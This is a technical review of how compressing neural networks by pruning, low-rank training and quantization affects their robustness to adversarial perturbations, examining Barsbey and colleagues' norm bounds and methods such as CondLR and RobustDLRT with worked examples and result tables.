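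If the Frobenius norm stays fixed, the right-hand side grows when fewer values dominate, when the remainder shrinks and when the spread widens.

For the toy matrix, with singular values 3 and 2, the bound is 3.06 at $k=1$ and 3.82 at $k=2$. The true spectral norm is 3 and the Frobenius norm is 3.61, so the theorem's bound can be looser than the Frobenius norm. It also saves no computation, because finding $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ requires computing the singular values, the largest of which is the spectral norm. Barsbey and colleagues accept a looser bound to get factors that a designer can interpret and act on.

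An upper bound that grows with compression doesn't prove that the spectral norm grows too. The paper's appendix supplies the missing half with a lower bound:

$$\|W\|_2^2\;\ge\;\frac{1-h\varepsilon^2}{k}\,\|W\|_F^2 .$$

A layer of width 300 with exactly 10 nonzero singular values must have a spectral norm of at least 32% of its Frobenius norm. If all 300 singular values were equal, the spectral norm would be 5.8% of the Frobenius norm. The inequality is informative only when the remainder is very small, below 0.058 at this width. It also applies to only one layer, and a network whose layers stretch their inputs strongly can still be insensitive to small input changes.

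The neuron version bounds the largest row sum of absolute weights, the layer norm that suits an ℓ∞ attacker:

$$\|W\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{1-\varepsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\varepsilon_r}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F .$$

The subscript $\nu$ marks quantities for the list of row sums, and $k_r$ and $\varepsilon_r$ describe how concentrated the weights are within each row. The bound rises when fewer rows dominate and falls when fewer weights dominate within each row. For a width of 400 with 20 equally dominant rows and no remainders, the middle factor is 20 if every row is dense and 2 if each row has only four nonzero weights. The bound therefore predicts that removing whole neurons affects ℓ∞ robustness differently from removing single weights.

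### From one layer to the robustness gap

Multiplying the layer bounds would assume perfectly aligned layers. A correction factor $A_l$ for each pair of neighbouring hidden layers relaxes this assumption. It resembles a factor in SeqLip but keeps only the $k$ dominant directions of each layer:

$$A_l=\max_{D}\frac{\big\|\sqrt{\Sigma_{l+1}}\,V_{l+1}^\top D\,U_l\sqrt{\Sigma_l}\big\|_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^{l}\,\sigma_1^{l+1}}}+R_l .$$

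Here $D$ runs over all on/off patterns of the units between the two layers, and the remainder $R_l$ accounts for the discarded singular directions. If both layers have the same $t=\sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}/\sigma_1}$, then $R_l=2t+t^2$. This remainder is large even when the discarded singular values are small. If the first of them is 1% of the largest singular value, $R_l$ is 0.21, and at about 17% it reaches 1. The factor can always be capped at 1, so beyond that point the correction has no effect.

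For two classes, a single output score with weight vector $C$ and an ℓ2 budget of $\delta$, the result is

$$\Delta_2^{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;\delta\,\|C\|_2\prod_{l=1}^{K-1}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W^l\|_F\right)\prod_{l=1}^{K-2}A_l ,$$

where, for simplicity, every layer has the same $k$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. The ℓ∞ version uses the neuron bound and $\|C\|_1$, so it avoids the conversion factor $\sqrt d$. Its alignment corrections can't share a layer, however. With three hidden layers there are two neighbouring pairs, both of which contain the middle layer, so only one pair gets a correction.

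### Slack that grows as the rank falls

Suppose a layer of width $h$ has $r$ equal singular values and the rest are zero. With $k=r$, the remainder and spread are both 0, and the one-layer theorem's bound is $\sqrt{h/r}$ times the true spectral norm, so it becomes looser as compression lowers the rank $r$. The table gives the values for a width of 300 and a Frobenius norm of 10.

| Rank | True spectral norm | Theorem's bound | Slack, one layer | Slack, two layers |
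|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 17 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 58 | 10 | 100 |

Below rank 18, the Frobenius norm alone gives a tighter bound than the theorem does. The theorem's bound is loose because its Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for $h$ nonzero singular values when there are only $r$. Replacing $\sqrt h$ with $\sqrt r$ would make the bound exact in every row of the table.

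Unequal singular values can't bring the slack below $\sqrt{h/r}$. For any layer of rank $r$ and any $k$, the slack is the product of two ratios. The first is the average of the $k$ largest singular values divided by the $k$-th, which is at least 1. The second is $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$ divided by the sum of all singular values, which is at least $\sqrt{h/r}$.

As the rank falls from 300 to 10, the product of the two true spectral norms rises 30-fold and the theorem's product rises 900-fold. The bound therefore exaggerates the increase in sensitivity, but it still ranks the networks in the correct order because its slack is larger for the more sensitive network.

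### The correlation on binary MNIST

Barsbey and colleagues tested the bound on the robustness gap using a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 300 units and varied the rank of the hidden layers by building each one as a product of two thin matrices. The bound was about an order of magnitude larger than the measured loss gap under attack, and the correlation between the two was 0.947. They write the coefficient as $\rho$, which can mean either Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the values, or Pearson's, which measures how close the points are to a straight line.

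If two layers have rank $r$, the bound is at least $300/r$ times the true gap. An attack can't find a gap larger than the true one, so the bound is also at least $300/r$ times the gap an attack finds. That ratio can be about ten only if the ranks are about 30 or more. At rank 10, the theorem alone would make it at least 30, before accounting for the flatness of the loss.

A bound can also correlate strongly with the true gap even when its slack varies a lot. For example, six pairs of flat-spectrum layers could have ranks 30, 60, 100, 150, 200 and 300, all with the same Frobenius norm. If the true gap is proportional to the product of the spectral norms, the slack ranges from 1 to 10, but the Pearson correlation between bound and gap is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

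The experiment supports only the claim that the bound puts networks in nearly the right order when rank is the only thing that varies. This is weak support for the formula, because any quantity that rises steadily as rank falls, such as $1/r$, would order them about as well. A harder test would include networks whose rank and robustness don't move together, such as networks of different depths, where plain norm products fail.

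The experiment does show which part of the bound did the work. As the rank fell, the product of the layers' spectral norms rose as expected, while alignment between layers showed no consistent pattern. Since local and global sensitivity rose together in these networks, using a global constant did not upset the order either. (The plotted values are not strictly upper bounds, because Barsbey and colleagues estimate the alignment factors with Greedy SeqLip.)

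### Where the attacks point

The proposed mechanism is that concentrated singular values leave the attacker a few very effective directions. For a perturbation $a$, a layer's output changes by

$$Wa=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i ,$$

where $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the layer's input and output directions. A perturbation of length 1 along $v_1$ comes out with length $\sigma_1$. If compression has moved weight from the small singular values to the large ones, that length grows, although the Frobenius norm is unchanged.

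Barsbey and colleagues tested this on MNIST with one hidden layer of 400 units and a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They reset the layer's Frobenius norm to a constant at every training step, so that the penalty could concentrate the weights but not shrink them. Stronger penalties let the networks keep their accuracy when the small singular values were removed, but sharply reduced their accuracy under attack. Consistent with the mechanism, the perturbations also lined up more with the dominant directions and changed the hidden representation more, relative to its length for the clean image.

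A comparison on CIFAR-10 illustrates the first of these effects. It took two networks of the same size, one with no penalty and one with a penalty strength of 0.05, and measured how closely 100 perturbations lined up with each of the first 20 input directions. The perturbations were spread across all 20 directions on the ordinary network but concentrated on a few on the compressible one.

Attackers without access to the network's weights can find these directions too. NES, for example, tries random perturbations and averages them, weighting each by how much it raises the loss. A perturbation that happens to point partly along $v_1$ affects the loss much more than others, so it pulls the average towards $v_1$. The randomness makes the search slow, which is why NES needed about 200 steps where PGD needed six.

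These measurements are better evidence for the mechanism than the correlation is, because they test how the attack works as well as how much damage it does. However, they come from networks with a single hidden layer, where alignment between hidden layers plays no role.

### Robust accuracy under sparsity penalties

The largest experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image transformers with group lasso: a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Group lasso penalizes the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths, which drives whole rows towards zero. The robust accuracies below are for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

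| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

At the strongest penalty, the ViT lost 27 points of robust accuracy and 9 points of clean accuracy. The Swin lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so a designer who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. At strengths up to 0.005, though, the penalty reduced robust accuracy by at most 3 points on either network, so mild sparsity was nearly harmless here.

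Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so no version of the bound applies to these two networks, and the results test the idea behind the theorem, not its formula. The same holds for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning CLIP with a sparsity penalty on one dataset of captioned photographs lowered its robust accuracy on ImageNet, which it had not been trained on.

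Group lasso also shrinks the weights, which can help robustness. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary group lasso penalty raised robust accuracy slightly at very low strengths, then lowered it at higher ones. For most of their convolutional networks, Barsbey and colleagues therefore used a version that penalizes only how unequal the row norms are. With that version, ResNet18 and a Wide ResNet still gained slightly at first and VGG16 did not, but all three lost robustness as the penalty grew.

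Several variations left the pattern intact:

- **Attack and norm.** Four other attacks, AutoAttack among them, gave qualitatively the same results. So did ℓ2 attacks on neuron-compressible networks and ℓ∞ attacks on spectrally compressible ones. The two layer norms tend to rise together. When the authors adjusted a random matrix of fixed Frobenius norm to maximize one of them, the other rose as well.
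- **Adversarial training.** Training on attacked images made all the networks more robust, but compressible ones remained less robust than the others by about the same relative amount.
- **Transfer.** The authors trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with different sparsity penalties, froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10. The networks with sparser pretraining were less robust on the new task. This fits the form of the bound, in which the hidden layers contribute the same factor whatever last layer follows them.
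- **Learning rate.** Compressibility can arise without any penalty. Raising the initial learning rate first improved ℓ∞ robustness, and the benefit disappeared once the rows became more compressible.

The prediction about single weights also held. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes individual weights to zero, offset some of the harm from row sparsity under ℓ∞ attacks. It did not help spectrally compressible networks under ℓ2 attacks, which is consistent with the ℓ2 bound having no term for sparsity within rows. This supports the theorem more specifically than the correlation of 0.947 does, because a general rule that compression hurts robustness would not have predicted it.

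Most of these experiments measured networks that were easy to compress but still had all their weights. Barsbey and colleagues removed filters (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) from adversarially trained ResNet18 networks. The network trained to be compressible never matched the clean or robust accuracy that an ordinary one had before pruning, but under heavier pruning the ordinary network failed and the compressible one performed considerably better. Training for compressibility is therefore a reasonable choice only for someone who has to prune heavily. Fine-tuning after pruning restored clean accuracy better than robust accuracy, even when it used adversarial images. They also tested pruning rules that were derived from their bound and, like some other compression methods, control layer norms.

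### Perturbations that fool many inputs

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, linked universal perturbations to singular vectors well before the work on compression. They searched for the input change of fixed size that a hidden layer's Jacobian stretches most. Using only 64 images, they built perturbations that fooled a network on more than 60% of 50,000 images. Their networks were ordinary image classifiers, so strong directions shared across images can exist even without deliberate compression.

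If compression strengthens a few directions of the weight matrices, it should make universal perturbations more effective, while larger weights without this concentration should not. Barsbey and colleagues tested both predictions on fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 units. In one series, they held each layer's Frobenius norm fixed and increased row sparsity. In the other, they used no sparsity penalty and raised the value at which they fixed the norm. Both changes made the networks less robust to ordinary attacks, but only sparsity also made them vulnerable to universal perturbations. The result was the same on ResNet18.

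The bound's total doesn't distinguish the two cases, because either change raises it. The prediction came from reading the bound's factors separately, and that use doesn't depend on how loose the bound is.

The bound correctly predicts that robust accuracy falls in the series with larger weights, but it suggests the wrong explanation. These networks had no biases, so doubling the weights of all four hidden layers multiplies every score by 16 and leaves every prediction unchanged, including those on attacked images. A larger permitted norm can therefore reduce robust accuracy only by changing which function training finds. The loss function is probably the cause. As when Chiron and colleagues relaxed the limit on $L$, a larger available scale likely lets training reach a low loss without enlarging the margins relative to the slope.

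Training against universal perturbations tests this in the opposite direction. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it greatly reduced the spread $\beta$ among each layer's dominant parts, so fewer directions stood out.

### Compressing after training

Other studies find that compression preserves or improves robustness. Barsbey and colleagues list three papers in which sparsity helped and four in which the effect depended on the kind and degree of compression or on the attack. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the theorem compares layers with equal Frobenius norms, and much practical compression changes that norm.

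Suppose an engineer trains the toy matrix normally and then deletes its smaller singular value, changing the singular values from 3 and 2 to 3 and 0. The spectral norm stays at 3, and the Frobenius norm falls from 3.61 to 3. A rank-one matrix trained with the Frobenius norm held at 3.61 would instead have a spectral norm of 3.61. Training towards low rank at a fixed Frobenius norm therefore raises the product of spectral norms, but deleting singular values after training never does. The compressibility theorem is misleading for deletion because its bound at $k=1$ rises from 3.06 to 4.24 although the layer's largest stretch has not changed.

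Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, applied three low-rank compression methods to the language models LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B. They kept between 70% and 30% of the sum of each layer's singular values, which corresponds to remainders $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 to 0.7. They measured how far accuracy dropped between clean and adversarially altered texts on three tasks: judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Compression generally made the drop smaller.

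This is evidence against the blanket claim that low rank harms robustness, but it is a weaker test than PGD on images. The altered texts came from an existing dataset, so they did not target the weak points of each compressed model. The attacks also replace words or characters, which is not a small change in any of the norms that the bounds use. Finally, the drop in accuracy under attack can shrink because clean accuracy fell. A model that goes from 90% to 40% under attack drops 50 points, while a compressed version that goes from 70% to 35% drops only 35, although it is wrong more often both with and without the attack.

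Pruning individual weights has also produced favourable results. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, describes 2019 work on lottery tickets, which are small subnetworks that train well on their own. Some had about 96% of the original weights removed and still had higher adversarial accuracy than the full network. The neuron bound allows for this because sparsity within rows lowers it, as long as the remaining weights aren't concentrated in a few rows. The ℓ2 bound gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

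## Compression methods that control layer norms

If concentrating a layer's weight in a few filters or singular values makes a network easier to attack, a compression method that limits this concentration should preserve more robustness at the same size. Researchers have tried this with pruning, low-rank training and quantization. Most of the gains are relative to other compressed networks, and many were measured using weak attacks.

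### Three changes taken from the bound

Barsbey and colleagues tested two changes to filter pruning on a ResNet18 they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The usual layerwise method removes the same share of filters from every layer. They instead used the same remainder ε for every layer, where ε is the share of a layer's total filter norm that pruning discards, and kept as many filters in each layer as that value required. They tried values of ε until the whole network had the desired size.

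For example, suppose one layer has filter norms of 10, 2, 1 and 1 and another has 4, 4, 3 and 3, so that each layer's norms add up to 14. Removing the two filters with the smallest norms from each layer discards 14% of the first total and 43% of the second. With a limit of 0.3 on ε, the first layer keeps one filter and loses 29%, while the second keeps three and loses 21%. Four filters remain either way, but the limit reduces the largest loss in either layer from 43% to 29%.

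This rule uses a quantity from the bound but does not minimize the bound, which falls as the remainder grows. A common ε more likely helps by keeping any single layer from becoming a bottleneck, a known problem with equal pruning ratios.

For the second change, Barsbey and colleagues penalized the variance of the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer during training. This follows more directly from the theorem, which contains the factor $1/(1-\beta)$ for the spread β among the dominant filters. Changing the first layer's norms to 6, 6, 1 and 1 removes the spread at $k=2$, and the theorem's bound on the largest norm, before its conversion to the Frobenius norm, falls from 30 to 6. The largest norm falls only from 10 to 6, so the penalty acts on the right quantity but achieves less than the bound suggests. Shrinking all the norms together also lowers their variance, so part of the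 benefit may come from smaller weights.

The two changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. In a separate experiment, Barsbey and colleagues penalized the alignment between neighbouring layers by adding

$$\big\|(U_k^{l})^\top V_k^{l+1}\big\|_F^2$$

to the loss. This is the sum of the squared overlaps between the $k$ strongest output directions of one layer and the $k$ strongest input directions of the next. At $k=1$ it equals 1 for the toy matrix followed by itself and 0 for the toy matrix followed by its quarter-turned version, two pairs with identical layer norms.

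The penalty does not account for the ReLUs. For square layers, it is useful only if $k$ is smaller than the width, because at full width the sum equals $k$ for any orientation of the layers. The penalty increased the robustness of compressible networks, but according to the paper, computational hurdles remain before practical use.

No compressed network in the previous section's pruning experiment beat the uncompressed baseline, and Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any method can fully remove the harm from concentrating weight in a few places. They suggest combining moderate pruning or low-rank approximation with quantization or with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one.

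### HARP and grouped kernel pruning

Barsbey and colleagues also tested two existing methods that aim at robustness for other reasons. HARP uses adversarial training and learns how much to prune from each layer. Grouped kernel pruning restructures the filters without adversarial training. On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, HARP produced smaller ℓ∞ layer norms than uniform pruning, and grouped kernel pruning produced smaller ones than ordinary filter pruning.

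Only HARP uses adversarial training, so it can't explain the smaller norms in both cases. It may not explain them for HARP either, because Liang and Huang found that adversarial training leaves these norms about the same or raises them. But two methods are a small sample, and the experiment did not vary the norms while holding everything else fixed, so the smaller norms may be a side effect of whatever makes these methods work.

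There is also little evidence that grouped kernel pruning resists strong attacks. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) lists the attacks that each method's designers used to test it. For grouped kernel pruning, these were PGD with very few steps and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step.

### The adversarial pruning benchmark

Adversarial pruning methods choose which weights to remove based on the loss on attacked images instead of clean ones. Piras and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers and found 26 such methods. Fifteen prune after training, six before training and five during it. The simplest criterion is to remove the weights with the smallest magnitude. The most common is to learn an importance score for each weight by training against attacks, and remove the weights with the lowest scores.

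Piras and colleagues found that only 9 of the 26 methods had been tested with AutoAttack, although some were older than AutoAttack. Only one paper reported robustness at several perturbation budgets. The papers also used different experimental set-ups, so the published results did not show which method was best. The team therefore retested the available methods under the same conditions with stronger attacks, mainly with ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

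Barsbey and colleagues describe HARP's benefits over pruning by weight magnitude as marginal. If HARP lowers the layer norms and still gains little, then the smaller norms probably added little robustness. This makes it less likely that norm control alone improves robustness much in adversarially trained networks.

Piras and colleagues note that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, and that a network with fewer parameters has more trouble representing it. This difficulty is unrelated to norms, so a pruning method can run into it even if it keeps every layer norm low.

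### Low-rank training with a nearly flat spectrum

Low-rank training never stores the full weight matrix. It trains three factors,

$$W=USV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ orthonormal columns and $S$ is an $r\times r$ matrix. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs then has $r(n+m+r)$ parameters. Removing 80% of the parameters of a 512 by 512 layer leaves a rank of about 49, and removing 94% leaves a rank of about 15. Because $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal, $W$ has the same nonzero singular values as the small matrix $S$, so monitoring them takes little computation.

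Unless a compression method controls them, the singular values of low-rank layers tend to spread out. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) trained the small image classifier LeNet5 on MNIST with 80% of its parameters removed. The condition numbers of the low-rank layers (the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value) grew drastically, while those of the full network grew only moderately. Savostianova and colleagues attribute this to the few remaining singular values having to become very large to match the full network's accuracy.

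Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, report the singular values of one layer of a VGG16. They ranged from 0.94 to 1.86 in the full network and from 0.82 to 2.78 after low-rank training at rank 64, so the largest was about 50% higher.

Savostianova and colleagues' method, CondLR, fixes this after every training step. It calculates the root mean square $s$ of the singular values of $S$ and moves any value outside a band around $s$ to the nearest edge. The band is narrow enough to guarantee a condition number of at most $1+\tau$. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.006.

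| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full network, orthogonal layers | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

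CondLR outperforms plain low-rank training at both 50% and 80% compression. Its best setting also outperforms the full network at 50%, but falls 4 points short of it at 80%. On MNIST, CondLR outperforms the full network even at 80% compression, with 95.0% against 93.3% at a budget of 0.06.

A flat spectrum does not seem to fully explain these gains. If it did, a tolerance of 0 should give the best result at both sizes, but at 50% compression it is 10 points worse than a tolerance of 0.1. The full network with orthogonal layers has a perfectly flat spectrum and is no more robust than the ordinary one. The test is also mild, since its budget of 0.006 is about 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the standard 8/255, and it uses FGSM, which is weaker than PGD.

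Schotthöfer and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty,

$$\mathcal R(S)=\big\|S^\top S-\alpha^2I\big\|_F,\qquad \alpha^2=\tfrac1r\|S\|_F^2 .$$

The RobustDLRT penalty $\mathcal R(S)$ is zero exactly when all singular values of $S$ are equal, and otherwise it is $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of their squares. The condition number of $S$ is at most $\exp\!\big(\mathcal R(S)/(\sqrt2\,\sigma_r^2)\big)$, where $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value. For the toy matrix, the penalty is 3.54 and the bound is 1.87, while the true condition number is 1.5. RobustDLRT also adjusts the rank of each layer during training, whereas users of CondLR have to choose it in advance.

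The experiments used two VGG networks and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on UCM, a set of aerial photographs. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs under FGSM with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Parameters removed | Full network | Plain low-rank | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 94% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 95% | 64.2% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
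| CIFAR-10, ViT | 75% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 69.3% |
| UCM, VGG16 | 96% | 76.4% | 72.4% | 78.7% |
| UCM, VGG11 | 95% | 78.7% | 67.6% | 73.0% |
| UCM, ViT | 88% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The penalty improved robustness in all six cases, by 2.5 to 8 points, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the full network's. The compressed network was more robust than the full one in only two cases. Schotthöfer and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength for each network, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

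They also used an attack called Mixup, and its much more impressive result is probably misleading. On CIFAR-10, the penalized VGG16 kept 87.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.025 and 81.3% at 0.75, while the full network fell from 71.5% to 16.1%. The attack did little more damage to the penalized network with thirty times the budget, so it was probably failing for a reason other than robustness, such as gradient masking. FGSM with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 lowered the penalized network's accuracy to 32.8%. Neither low-rank study used AutoAttack, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would survive it.

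Schotthöfer and colleagues also compared their method, RobustDLRT, with CondLR under the attack with budget 0.006. They list 54.2% accuracy for RobustDLRT with 94% of parameters removed and 36.7% for CondLR with 80% removed. Most of this difference comes from the choice of CondLR setting and from the baselines. The 36.7% is for a tolerance of 0.5, and Savostianova and colleagues had reported 42.4% with a tolerance of 0. The full networks also differed, at 53.7% for RobustDLRT and 46.4% for CondLR. Relative to its own full network, RobustDLRT gained 0.4 points and CondLR with a tolerance of 0 lost 4, so RobustDLRT still did better, and at a much higher compression ratio.

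### Why the condition number is not a bound for low-rank layers

Both papers justify their methods with the inequality that the relative change in a network's output, divided by the relative change in its input, is at most the product of the layers' condition numbers times a factor for the activations. This has an advantage over the norm product because multiplying a layer by a constant doesn't change its condition number.

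The inequality can fail for a layer that discards some directions, as low-rank layers do by design. For example, a layer that keeps the first coordinate of its input and replaces the second with 0 has only one nonzero singular value, 1, so its condition number in the papers' definition is 1. It maps the input $(1,100)$ to $(1,0)$. Adding $(1,0)$ to that input changes it by about 1% of its length but doubles the output, so the relative sensitivity is about 100, although the condition number is 1. Activations cause a similar problem. Savostianova and colleagues list several with a finite factor, including the leaky ReLU, but not the ordinary ReLU, which can output zero for a nonzero input.

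The condition number is therefore a heuristic here. The spectral norm gives a better reason to prefer a flat spectrum, because among matrices with the same rank and Frobenius norm, those whose nonzero singular values are all equal have the smallest spectral norm.

### Smaller weights or a flatter spectrum

Some methods that claim to control the condition number do not flatten the spectrum. In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), Feng, Lin and colleagues prune 90% or 95% of a network's individual weights and test the pruned network with AutoAttack. Wei, Xu and colleagues took a similar approach earlier in *Learning Extremely Lightweight and Robust Model with Differentiable Constraints on Sparsity*. Both start from the observation that heavily pruned weight matrices tend to be ill-conditioned. But to control the condition number, Feng and colleagues penalize the logarithm of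 the squared Frobenius norm, and the gradient of this penalty shrinks all singular values by the same percentage.

The next table shows what each method does to the toy matrix. For the two penalties, it shows the result of one gradient step in which the step size times the penalty strength is 0.1.

| Method | Singular values | Condition number | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 and 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.61 |
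| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 2.67 and 2.43 | 1.10 | 3.61 |
| RobustDLRT penalty | 2.58 and 2.28 | 1.13 | 3.44 |
| Logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm | 2.95 and 1.97 | 1.50 | 3.55 |

CondLR changes the shape of the spectrum and keeps its scale. The RobustDLRT penalty mostly changes the shape but also shrinks the weights a little. The logarithmic penalty directly changes only the scale, so it can improve the condition number only through its effect on the rest of training.

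Flattening can only partly control the spectral norm, because at a fixed Frobenius norm even a flat layer's spectral norm rises as its rank falls. Going from rank 512 to rank 15 raises it 5.8-fold, and only smaller weights can offset that increase. In the fixed-norm experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, robustness depended on both scale and concentration.

This may also explain why moderate sparsity can help. Feng and colleagues found that moderate sparsity improved robustness but heavy pruning brought the vulnerability back. In a wide layer with Gaussian weights, removing the smallest 90% of weights by magnitude leaves 44% of the sum of squares. The Frobenius and spectral norms both fall to about 66% of their original values. The shape of the spectrum hardly changes, so this kind of pruning does not concentrate the weight in a few directions. Over ten such layers the norm product falls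 about 60-fold, but the network's scores shrink too, so the smaller product doesn't prove that the pruned network is more robust.

Heavier pruning makes a layer's rows more uneven. At 90% sparsity, a row of 512 weights keeps about 51 of them, and the number varies little from row to row. At 99%, it keeps about 5 on average, and if the surviving weights are in random places, about 4% of rows keep one weight or none, leaving nearly empty rows next to much stronger ones. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that compression might also help by reducing the alignment between layers and by closing off directions in which real data never vary.

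### Quantization

Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits by rounding them to a grid. It does not remove filters or singular values, so it does not necessarily concentrate a layer's weight. But rounding introduces errors, which layers with large norms amplify.

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes this effect for activations. Rounding to whole numbers sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the norm product does not apply. One can repair the bound with an extra term. If two values differ by $t$ and the grid step is $\Delta$, the rounded values differ by at most $t+\Delta$. For layers with norm $L$ and $n$ units, the difference $e_k$ between the clean and the attacked signal after layer $k$ then satisfies

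$$e_k\;\le\;L\,e_{k-1}+\Delta\sqrt n .$$

After ten layers with $L=2$, the limit is $1{,}024\,e_0+1{,}023\,\Delta\sqrt n$. With $L=1$ it is $e_0+10\,\Delta\sqrt n$. Keeping the norms at 1 therefore prevents the layers from amplifying the attacker's perturbation or the rounding errors. Rounding can also help when the perturbation is small, because many activations then round to the same value as they would without it.

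The paper adds a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Ordinary quantization made a Wide ResNet clearly less robust. With the penalty, the quantized network was more robust than the full-precision one, especially at one bit. These results predate AutoAttack, and rounding can cause gradient masking, so they may overstate robustness. Attacks without access to the network gave the same pattern as attacks with full access, which is somewhat reassuring.

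Later work applied the idea to weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) uses the spectral norm of $\Delta W$, the rounded weights minus the original ones, to measure the damage from rounding a layer's weights. Rounding changes the layer's output by at most this norm times the length of its input. Computing the norm requires no data, and *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) uses it to choose the quantization for each layer separately. Both papers treat the damage as large when the norm is above 1.

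The choice of norm affects the size of the compressed network. Suppose the weights of a 500 by 784 layer are rounded to a grid with step $\Delta$, and the rounding errors are independent and uniform between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$. The error matrix then has a spectral norm of about $14.5\,\Delta$ and a Frobenius norm of about $181\,\Delta$. The grid step can be as large as 0.069 if the spectral norm must stay below 1, but only 0.0055 if the Frobenius norm must. Using the Frobenius norm would therefore take between three and four extra bits per weight.

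The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, however, because the error norm depends on how the layers are scaled. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network and its quantization grid up tenfold, and the next layer and its grid down tenfold, leaves the quantized network's function unchanged but makes the first error norm ten times larger and the second ten times smaller. Dividing each error norm by the norm of its layer would avoid this. Even a very small error norm only guarantees that the quantized network behaves like the original on both clean and attacked inputs, so a network that was easy to fool before quantization stays easy to fool.
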